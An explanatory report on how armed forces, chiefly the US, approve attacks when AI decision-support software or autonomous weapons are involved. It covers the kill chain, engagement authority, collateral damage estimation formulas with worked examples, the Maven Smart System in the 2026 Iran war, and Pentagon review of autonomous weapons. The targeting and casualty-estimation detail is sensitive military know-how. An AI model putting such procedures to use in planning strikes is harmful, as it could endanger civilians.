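# Military approval chains for AI-assisted and autonomous attacks: commanders, legal advisers and higher authority

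## How an attack is approved and where AI systems enter

An approval chain is the line of people whose agreement an armed force needs before it attacks a target. Armed forces settle much of it before any fighting starts. Orders specify which commander may approve an attack on a given kind of target, which cases that commander must refer to a superior, and when a military lawyer gives advice. Artificial intelligence now enters this process through software that finds and ranks possible targets, and through weapons that select their own targets once someone has switched them on. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, the US military used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any previous conflict.

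The chain of command runs from the head of government or the defence minister (in the United States, the President and the Secretary of Defense) through the commander of a region or an operation down to the unit that fires. Each commander has a staff. Intelligence officers find and study targets, operations officers plan and run the attacks, and a legal adviser, who in the US forces is a uniformed lawyer known as a judge advocate, gives an opinion on the law. A commander with engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on a given kind of target, may approve the attack, refuse it, or escalate the decision, while the advisers can only try to persuade. Escalation here means only passing a decision to a higher level of command, though in most military writing it means a conflict getting worse.

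### One target, six steps

US forces divide an attack into six steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for all the US services. Commanders are to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

Suppose a drone flying over a road outside a village films a long truck under a net. In the *find* step, an intelligence analyst watching the video decides whether to treat the truck as a possible target that needs quick action, hand it to colleagues who plan attacks over a longer period, keep watching it, or discard it. If the truck turns out to be an ambulance, it goes on the no-strike list, the register of things that forces may not attack.

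To *fix* the truck, analysts and sensor operators turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and where it is, accurately enough to use a weapon against it. This step produces a positive identification, in military terms, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay within reach, which sets how much time everyone else has. Sensor operators then *track* the truck, and if they lose sight of it behind a hill, they have to fix it again, or even find it again.

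*Target* is the step in which someone approves or refuses the attack. Operations officers first check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when, against whom and with whose approval forces may attack. They choose a suitable weapon, make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way, and obtain a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. The legal adviser also advises at this step, though the Joint Chiefs want a judge advocate immediately available at every level of command throughout the process. The commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, then decides. According to the doctrine, this work can take a long time, and staff may start it while colleagues are still fixing and tracking.

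In the *engage* step, the order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it. The crew and their controllers keep checking the truck's identity before and during the attack, because a target can change between approval and impact. Analysts then *assess* whether the weapon hit and what it did, and may recommend another strike. NATO's version adds a step, *exploit*, for gathering intelligence from the result. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), read that version as keeping identification in the same place as the American one, at least for quick attacks.

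An aircraft that carries both a camera and weapons can take a target through the first five of the six steps by itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The length of the approval chain therefore varies a good deal from one attack to the next, depending mainly on how much time there is.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

In deliberate targeting, commanders and planners prepare an attack in advance, for example on a radar station that has stood on the same hill for ten years. Analysts can study the station for weeks and assemble a folder on it, and intelligence agencies can check their work. The commanders of the air, land and sea forces then nominate it for attack, and the joint force commander, who commands all of them in the operation, approves a ranked list of targets or delegates that approval. Planners assign an aircraft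 and a time to the attack. They plan daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as decades old. By the time the aircraft takes off, the six steps are mainly a way to confirm the decision made days before, or to call off the attack if something has changed.

The truck on the road requires dynamic targeting, which covers targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. Some of these targets were already known but not scheduled for attack that day, and others were unexpected. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standard of care to both as to planned targets, but accept that an approver will often know less about them. Staff may attack once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, even if the target's folder contains little information.

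Many attacks combine deliberate and dynamic targeting. For example, planners can use deliberate targeting to work out how to destroy a particular launcher, then attack it dynamically when it appears. For the most urgent targets, the doctrine recommends deciding as much as possible beforehand, including who may approve the attack. Most details of how staffs do this hour by hour are not public. The services' detailed manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

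### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whether the approver has three days or three minutes, the law of war imposes the same three duties.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of that moment. Those last words matter. A school in which enemy troops have taken up position can become a military objective, and it may stop being one when they leave. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection until they stop. (The United States reads "military action" broadly enough to cover objects that sustain a war effort, and the treaty definition does not mention these.)

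*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the collateral damage estimate provides the forecast of harm. No estimate can determine whether that harm would be excessive, so the approver has to judge that.

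*Precautions* are practical steps meant to protect civilians: checking that the target is what it seems, choosing a weapon or time that endangers fewer people, warning civilians unless the attack depends on surprise, and cancelling or suspending the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

For the truck, these duties mean the approver must ask whether it is a launcher or a crane going to a building site, how many people live in the nearest houses, and whether a smaller warhead would be enough or the attack could wait until the truck has left the village. The approver has probably never seen the road and relies on what other people, and increasingly software, have put on a screen.

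### What approvers see, and when they approve

Decision-support systems are computerised tools that can filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend actions, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A person still decides on the attack. The idea is older than the current AI systems. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already encouraging commanders to automate steps of the targeting process where they could, while warning them against relying on automation for expertise.

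"Decision support" includes both software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they matter differently to an approver. If an image-recognition model labels a crane as a launcher, the approver receives false information, but a second look at the picture may expose the error. A program that ranks targets also affects which pictures the approver looks at. If it ranks a truck first out of four hundred candidates, the label may be correct, but the approver may never learn that the ranking gave no weight to a nearby village.

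An autonomous weapon system also changes when an attack is approved. Blanchard and Bruun define it as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, by matching sensor data to a pre-programmed profile. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines. If a commander sends such a weapon to search twenty kilometres of road for two hours, with a profile for truck-mounted launchers, the commander has to approve the attack before anybody has found a truck. In this advance approval, the commander sets the type of target, the area and the time, and the weapon carries out the remaining steps of the kill chain. The three legal duties still apply, but the commander must forecast the danger to civilians along the whole road over two hours, without a picture of the spot where the weapon will strike. The US Defense Department's Directive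 3000.09 requires designs that leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the question of where human judgement "sits in time" increasingly central to command.

If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the result can be an immediate lethal attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore describe the decision-support system's risk as indirect. The approval chain has a chance to catch the mistake before anyone acts, but they acknowledge that this chance can become very small, because people who over-rely on a system's recommendations can become passive approvers. Some weapons also have only limited autonomy: a person chooses the target and software guides the last stretch of the attack, perhaps after the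 radio link has failed. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes the retired Air Force general David Deptula, who distinguishes AI "supporting" the kill chain from AI "controlling" it. The distinction is clear in principle, but whether AI supported or controlled a given strike depends on what the approver had time to check.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision-support system for targeting is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2024, the version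 used by Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including satellites and drones. Before Maven, analysts collected such material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, who headed the original project, has estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data.

A yellow box on the user's map marks an object that an image-recognition model has detected in satellite or drone video, and a person is supposed to check the label. In a video, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next stage, which is moving the detection into a targeting workflow. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* transcribes the video's description of this step as "this is what we do: left click, right click, left click". The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other means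 of attack, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen.

A commander has to approve the strike at some point in the Maven workflow. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises, describes requests moving digitally from intelligence analysts to the decision-makers who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. The chain of command gives its approval inside the software. By this account, the existing approval chain remains in place and operates through Maven. In the CSIS account, a "user" picks the target, chooses the weapon and orders the strike, but it is unclear whether that user is an analyst or a commander with engagement authority. The software could support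 either arrangement, and which one a headquarters uses depends on its orders and how it has set up its user accounts.

Probasco reports that in those exercises a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than two thousand that the US ran in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result may not hold in war, and needing fewer people to prepare a decision does not necessarily mean needing fewer to approve it. But cutting those staff also removes people who might have noticed, while moving a target from one system to the next, that a supposed launcher looked like a crane.

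Maven has since gained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let users question the data in ordinary English and ask for possible courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude has done this work, although the Pentagon and the company fell out in 2026 over limits on its use, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using it. Claude was one part of the larger Maven system at Central Command, according to Defense One (2026), although some reports from the Iran war said that it chose the targets.

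The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. American officials insist that people made the decisions throughout. *AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026) also describes humans selecting every target, and says a commander produces the options from a database that an intelligence directorate maintains.

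The strike counts cannot confirm or refute this, because they do not show how long anyone looked at each target or how many targets approvers rejected. The opening day's count is especially hard to interpret, because a target struck in the first hours of a war may have been on an approved list for months. In that case the execution was fast, but the approval could have been slow. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and in May it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in the US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

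## Who may approve an attack and what sends the decision higher

American officials insist that people made every decision to attack in the Iran war. If so, secret orders determined who could approve a strike and how much expected harm to civilians each person could accept without asking a superior. Older American documents and accounts from people who worked on targeting show how such orders work.

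### The power to approve

Engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, is narrower than command. A colonel who commands a drone squadron trains and disciplines its crews and decides who flies, but the power to approve their strikes may belong to a general in another country who doesn't command the squadron. The crew physically control the weapon and can break off an attack if a bus drives into view, but except in self-defence they may not attack until someone with engagement authority for that kind of target approves. The legal adviser neither controls the weapon nor has the authority to approve its use.

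Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, describes how attacks were approved in a strike cell, an operations room for targets that turn up at short notice. He supported special operations task forces in Central Command's area as a Navy judge advocate between 2006 and 2016. Operations officers, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and a judge advocate staffed the cell day and night, and one officer, the "target engagement authority", made the decision. In Huntley's experience, real cases were not so different from a scene in the film *Eye in the Sky*. A commander is watching two suicide bombers prepare an attack when her camera feed fails. A girl is just outside the building, and the commander's lawyer tells her that someone higher up must approve the strike because the likely harm is so great.

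Practice can make the authority to approve an attack look more widely shared than it is. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, the geographer Craig Jones describes a Baghdad task force during the war against Islamic State. Each specialist had a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other, and the commander authorised a strike once every paddle showed green. An official who worked there told Jones that this sometimes took seconds. A specialist could evidently hold up an attack by showing red, but only the commander could approve it.

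In the United States, engagement authority passes down the chain of command from the President to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commander, who is responsible for a region. (The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, advises them but is not in this chain.) The combatant commander can delegate authority to the commander of a particular operation, who can delegate it to a general overseeing a strike cell. Below the general are the commander of the troops on the ground, who mostly requests strikes rather than approving them, and the crew. Each delegation carries conditions, and a superior can take the authority back.

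Officials at the upper levels rarely review individual targets. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) describes how political leaders and senior commanders make critical decisions long before anyone sees a weapon. For example, a defence secretary who sets the conditions under which a general may attack trucks shapes hundreds of later decisions about individual trucks.

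### What sends a case up

The most detailed public account of what sends an attack decision higher is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US forces that a classified version has since replaced. Its most mechanical trigger was the non-combatant cutoff value, which rules of engagement could set. This was the highest number of civilian casualties that staff could forecast for an attack without having to refer it higher. If the forecast exceeded the cutoff, staff labelled the target "CDE 5 High" (CDE stands for collateral damage estimation), and only the defence secretary or the President could approve the attack, unless orders had delegated that decision. The secretary or the President normally set the cutoff, but the combatant commander could set it if they had not.

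Other decisions went to higher authority because of what the target was or where it stood. Commanders had to treat a target as "sensitive" if the likely civilian harm, political consequences or other bad effects exceeded limits in the operation's orders. For example, an enemy missile shed near a border would be sensitive if planners could not keep the blast from reaching the neighbouring country, even if they forecast no civilian harm. A raised canal could also make a target sensitive, because breaching it might flood the surrounding land.

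Under the 2015 instruction, the process stopped if nobody had positively identified the target, no matter who had the authority to approve the attack. Referring a weak identification to a higher headquarters helps only if that headquarters has more intelligence, such as a newer satellite picture or an intercepted call.

Location has the most effect on who must approve a strike outside the places where the United States regards itself as fighting a war. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* cites a leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, which found that commanders needed the agreement of seven decision-makers, including the President, any one of whom could stop the operation. Two independent kinds of intelligence also had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation. In Iraq or Afghanistan, a general could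 approve many strikes without meeting any of these requirements.

None of these triggers changes the law. Neither a captain nor the President may approve an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A forecast below the cutoff does not make an attack lawful either. Killing four civilians to destroy one empty truck could well be excessive, even if a general's orders let him approve strikes forecast to kill ten.

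### How staff estimate civilian harm

Analysts build a collateral damage estimate around five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or the same weapon used differently, spare them and still have the intended effect on the target? If not, how many casualties should the commander expect? Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher authority have to make the decision?

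To answer the second and third questions, analysts work through up to five levels, stopping at the first that gives a "low" estimate. At Level 1, they draw a line around the target at a distance that covers the effects of nearly any conventional weapon the US owns. If the area inside contains nothing that needs protection, the estimate is low and the attack needs no special restrictions. If it contains a house, they go to Level 2, which uses a radius for precision-guided weapons in general. If the estimate still isn't low, they go to Level 3, which uses a radius for a particular warhead and fuze.

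Each radius allows for inaccuracy as well as blast and fragments. Suppose that 90 percent of a type of bomb land within 3 metres of where the crew aim them, and that 90 percent of recorded target positions are within 4 metres of the true position. Analysts combine the two errors as √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres, and add this to the reach of the warhead. At the edge of a radius for the first three levels, someone standing in the open in a summer uniform should have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

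At Level 4, planners set the fuze so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, which absorbs most of the fragments. The main remaining danger is that nearby buildings could collapse on the people inside, so the radius now marks the distance at which the blast would do less than 1 percent structural damage. Each higher level adds restrictions on the attack, which increase the risk that it fails or exposes the aircrew.

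If a house is still inside the radius, analysts count people at Level 5. They do this for each affected building with a short formula:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

Analysts take the number of people from a table for the country or region, which lists typical densities for homes, schools, shops and other places by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. They can substitute better local information. The casualty factor is 1, or 0.25 for people indoors when only the outer half of the radius reaches their building. Analysts add up the results for all the buildings, round up, and compare the total with the cutoff. Some targets, including buildings that both soldiers and civilians use, go to Level 5 regardless of the earlier results.

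The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that the estimate is not an exact science or a precise count. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, in which the bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target. The instruction did not require an estimate for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon. The main parts of the method survive. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes the casualty worksheet, the tables of radii and a software tool.

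### The same target with three approvers

Every number in the following example is invented, including the approval limits. An enemy force assembles rockets in a workshop. Across the street is a two-storey block of flats, 100 feet long and 40 feet wide, with 8,000 square feet of floor. Half of that, 4,000 square feet, is within the radius of a large bomb, with a casualty factor of 1. The density table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day, when most residents are out, and three by night. The casualty estimate is therefore 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 by day and 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 by night. A smaller bomb's radius does not reach the flats, so its estimate is zero. For simplicity, the example treats every casualty as a death.

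The invented orders let a colonel in the strike cell approve attacks with no estimated deaths. A major general may approve attacks with up to 5 estimated deaths, and the theatre commander up to 10. Attacks with higher estimates go to the defence secretary.

| Attack on the workshop | Estimated civilian deaths | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Small bomb, any time | 0 | Colonel |
| Large bomb by day | 4 | Major general |
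| Large bomb by night | 12 | Defence secretary |

If the small bomb would destroy the workshop, the staff can choose it and keep the decision at their own level. They can also wait for morning, which moves the decision down from the secretary to the general. The threshold's designers presumably want this result, since in this case the safer attack is easier to approve. The 2015 method has a standard label, "Day attack only", for a target that is under the cutoff by day and over it by night.

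An analyst's judgement can also change who must approve an attack without making anyone safer. If the analyst judges that only the outer half of the radius reaches the flats, the casualty factor falls from 1 to 0.25. The affected area and the number of people asleep in the flats stay the same, but the night estimate falls from 12 to 3. The major general may then approve an attack that would otherwise have needed the defence secretary's approval. An honest mistake of a few metres would have the same result.

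### Self-defence

Troops under fire do not have to go through this process. A self-defence strike responds to a hostile act or to demonstrated hostile intent, meaning behaviour that gives good reason to expect an imminent attack. Huntley explains that the highest-ranking person on the ground may then have the power to call in a strike that would normally need a general's approval. The troops often need no formal damage estimate. Instead, someone with special training, such as the controller who directs aircraft onto targets, may make a quick "field" estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk. The strike must still be proportionate, and the ground commander must take feasible precautions.

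The self-defence exception can be stretched through claims of hostile intent. Huntley discusses an investigation in which the New York Times accused special operations personnel of labelling strikes as self-defence to escape the restrictions on other attacks. A former officer told the newspaper that even a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes count as a threat. In Huntley's own experience, the car alone would not have been enough. He would have wanted to know, for example, whether it had just left a known bomb factory, or whether intelligence had picked up its occupants talking about an attack. Both accounts may be accurate, for different units. They suggest that tightening the ordinary approval rules has less effect if troops can choose which rules apply.

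The exception applies only partly to defending partner forces. The President or the defence secretary must first authorise strikes in defence of a particular partner, and the combatant commander may delegate that power further only with permission. However, that authorisation may come years before a given strike. Investigators have found such strikes especially dangerous to civilians, notably in Syria, where American troops were often not present to check what the partner told them.

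### How approval levels have moved

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. This could mean that Rumsfeld's review was a formality, or that commanders dropped or changed their weaker proposals because they would have to defend them to him.

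In the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, the cutoffs were lower, but people of lower rank could approve strikes. USA Today reported in April 2016 that the cutoff ranged from zero to ten depending on the area, and that the Pentagon had recently loosened it. Lloyd Austin, who ran Central Command for the first part of the campaign, was known to give some flexibility to field commanders whose cutoff would have stopped a strike, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. The Associated Press reported in February 2017 that a directive the previous December had allowed some coalition troops in Iraq to call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell. About 85 percent of the campaign's targets were dynamic, according to the Lieber Institute, so sending most of them to a distant headquarters for approval would have been difficult.

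The Pentagon removed the cutoff value when it replaced the 2015 instruction in 2018. It told Defense Daily that this was one of the lessons of the Islamic State campaign. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, objected that a cutoff forces commanders to discuss, before they enter a theatre, how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon answers that its estimation process is rigorous and that it keeps updating it with data from strikes. Removing the cutoff also took away one automatic reason to ask a superior. Holewinski's argument omits one drawback of a cutoff, that an approver may come to treat any number below it as permission, but removing the number is unlikely to make a careless approver more careful about proportionality. Orders for a particular operation can still reserve strikes with high estimates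 for senior commanders.

U.S. presidents have repeatedly changed the rules for strikes outside war zones. In May 2013, Barack Obama required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt, with officials in Washington reviewing proposed targets. Donald Trump replaced this in October 2017 with the Principles, Standards, and Procedures (PSP). The President would approve a plan for a country, and commanders could then approve strikes under that plan. Joe Biden restored case-by-case White House approval as an interim measure in January 2021 and issued a permanent policy in October 2022.

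Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the PSP, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The press learned of the change in February, after Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, met with Africa Command and signed a directive there easing the limits on strikes. Hegseth confirmed the change on 28 February. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reports that commanders could now strike without case-by-case approval from Washington. One condition was that the government had already designated the targets as terrorists, according to an official cited in Military Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). The official said the change was made partly because approvals had been slow under Biden. A senior defence official told CBS News that they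 expected the new process to weaken terrorist groups faster but also to raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

Since then, routine decisions have moved towards the unit, but politically conspicuous operations still start with the President. The White House records that Trump himself ordered the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and, from that September, the attacks on alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The Department of Defense's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* gives commanders more room to decide how to respond to threatening drones.

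The public evidence for the 2026 war with Iran is mostly rhetoric. On 2 March, Hegseth said that American forces were fighting "with maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement" (quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*). "Maximum authorities" suggests that he and Trump had delegated a great deal, but he did not say who could approve what. Rules of engagement certainly existed, since any such delegation is part of them. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) objects less to the phrase than to Hegseth's actions over the previous year, when he weakened the posts and procedures meant to keep US forces within the law of war.

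### Allies that can refuse

In a coalition, a strike may need approval from two chains. The coalition's commander approves the target, and the country whose aircraft will attack it checks the strike against its own law and rules of engagement. Many countries give this job to an officer in the coalition's air operations centre, known as the red card holder, who can stop that country's aircraft from carrying out the strike. The commander can still ask another member to do it, unless all members must agree on the target. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, France objected to several targets in Belgrade, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing there.

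Countries also differ on how much weight to give an estimate. Doctrine from the French forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls the estimation method a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". The American method was also advisory, but under US orders its result could send the decision to a higher authority.

An officer with the power to refuse an attack needs good information to use that power well. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after the Dutch red card holder had cleared the target. The estimate predicted no civilian deaths, but the American method does not count secondary explosions. The explosives in the factory blew up, wrecked the neighbourhood and killed dozens of civilians. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American intelligence, so the red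 card holder could veto the attack but had little information to judge it independently.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main case in which the United States does not delegate the decision. Only the President may order their use, and neither Congress nor the defence secretary has to agree. The crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos physically control the weapons but may not use them without an authenticated order. Britain likewise reserves the decision for its prime minister, and France for its president.

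A US nuclear strike requires approval at the highest possible level, but only from one person, the President, whereas a drone strike in Yemen in 2011 needed seven approvers. However, in the late 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the President.

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision. Human involvement in informing the decision matters because a President with a few minutes to decide depends almost entirely on the warning system's reports.

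### When software supplies the estimate

AI could be used at several points in the damage estimate. An image-recognition model might identify the buildings near a target, and another program might estimate how many people are in them from phone signals or video. According to Defense Daily, analysts already use algorithms to inform targeting, though "algorithms" can include software much simpler than current AI.

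In the workshop example, a model might mistake the flats for offices. The table assumes three people per 1,000 square feet in flats at night but only one in offices, so the estimate for a night attack with the large bomb would be 4 instead of 12. Because 4 is within the major general's limit, he would make a decision that belonged to the defence secretary, who would never hear of the case. Nothing on the general's screen would mark it as a close call. Referral by number protects civilians well when the estimate is right or too high, but fails when it is badly too low, which is when a second look would be most useful.

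Human analysts also mistake flats for offices, and a second look at a higher level may not add much. If the secretary's staff use the same model and the same pictures, they will probably make the same mistake. Skipping their review matters more if they would have sent the case to an analyst with other sources. Analysts tend to err in different ways, whereas a model that mistakes one block of flats for offices may do so with every similar block in the city, and so keep decisions on a whole series of strikes at too low a level. A model can also make the opposite error and send senior commanders too many harmless cases. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibrating the current method would give commanders more freedom where it now overestimates civilian harm and protect civilians where it underestimates it.

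Better calibration would still leave a larger problem. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, and the estimate mainly counts civilians near the target. It does not count people inside a building that staff have wrongly classified as military. On the first day of the Iran war, the strike on the school in Minab killed at least 175 people, according to The New Republic. Satellite images from 2013 showed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the base. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), thinks outdated intelligence is a more likely cause than AI, and writes that people had validated the strike. If the files those people used still showed the school as part of the base, the estimate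 did not include the children inside, and even a cutoff of zero might not have sent the decision to anyone higher.

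## Approving an autonomous weapon before it selects a target

People approve an autonomous weapon's attacks in advance, by deciding whether to have the weapon, whether to use it on a particular mission, and within what limits. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to search twenty kilometres of road for two hours, looking for truck-mounted launchers. The commander does not know what the drone will hit, and nobody approves the attack when it finds a truck. In contrast, a general who approves a strike on a rocket workshop knows which building the crew will bomb, even if the intelligence about it is wrong.

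### Three decisions in advance

Senior Pentagon officials decide whether US forces may have such a drone, perhaps years before anyone uses it in war. They consider what kinds of target it is for and where it is meant to operate, but they know nothing about this road.

A commander in the theatre decides whether to send the drone against these launchers, which requires engagement authority, as any attack does. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons does not name a rank for this decision, so the rules of engagement must specify whether a colonel may make it or must refer it to a general.

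The commander also approves which stretch of road the drone may search, for how long, and for which types of vehicle. Operators then enter these limits into the drone and activate it. One order can cover both the mission and its limits, but the limits can be wrong even when the decision to use the drone is right, for example if they let it search past a village market at noon.

| Decision | Who makes it in US forces | What they decide about the drone |
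|---|---|---|
| System | Senior Pentagon officials | Whether to develop it, and later whether to field it |
| Mission | Commander with engagement authority | Whether to use it against these launchers |
| Limits | The same commander, advised by staff | Area, duration and types of target |

The limits a commander sets on where and when a drone may attack strongly affect the risk of hitting the wrong target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone searching for launchers will see 300 other trucks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking each one for a launcher. The chance that it attacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. If the commander chooses a shorter stretch of road and a quieter hour, so that the drone sees only 75 such trucks, the chance falls to about 7 percent.

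This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a local type of crane resembles the profile, the drone may attack every crane of that type it meets. The commander therefore needs to know how often the drone errs on roads like this one, which only testing can show. An error rate measured on empty desert tracks may be of little use near a village.

### The Pentagon's senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets the rules for approving a system. The rules depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile that homes in on the one launcher its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous. The drone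 on the road is autonomous because its operator has chosen only a class of vehicle.

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon is reviewed again before it is fielded (made available for operations), with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. All three reviewers must agree each time. A working group helps them, with officials from their offices, the Pentagon's general counsel, its testing and AI offices, and the Joint Staff.

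Before development, the reviewers mostly examine a design and a set of plans. For the drone, they would have to verify that:

- commanders and operators could exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force;
- it would finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator;
- its way of choosing targets, together with the plan for using it, took account of the risk to everything that was not a target;
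- its design would limit failures, tampering and their consequences;
- there were plans to test it realistically and to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI; and
- lawyers had completed a preliminary review.

Before the military fields the drone, the reviewers need evidence that it works. Testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy tactics such as decoys. Operators must have training, controls they understand and clear procedures for switching the drone's functions on and off. Programmers must have shown that they can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The military must also have a way to notice when the surroundings, the incoming data or the way people use the drone changes enough to cause failures. Lawyers must have completed a full legal review.

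The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon does not have to be free of errors to be approved. The department points out that a weapon could reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if engineers substantially change its software or commanders want to use it on substantially different missions, targets or terrain. A drone approved for desert roads would probably need a new review before it searched city streets. It is harder to say when an updated image-recognition model makes the drone a substantially different weapon, and the directive sets no numerical test. The armed service that owns the drone can ask the working group for advice.

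### Exemptions and waivers

Many weapons need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Defensive weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, are also exempt. These may select only equipment as targets, not people, and must be defending a base with people in it, a crewed vehicle or vessel, or an uncrewed one deployed on operations. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

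The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the makers' intention as well as the engineering. Two drones might have the same sensors and similar software, but only one might need a senior review, because its makers intended it to choose targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the definitions because there is so little agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

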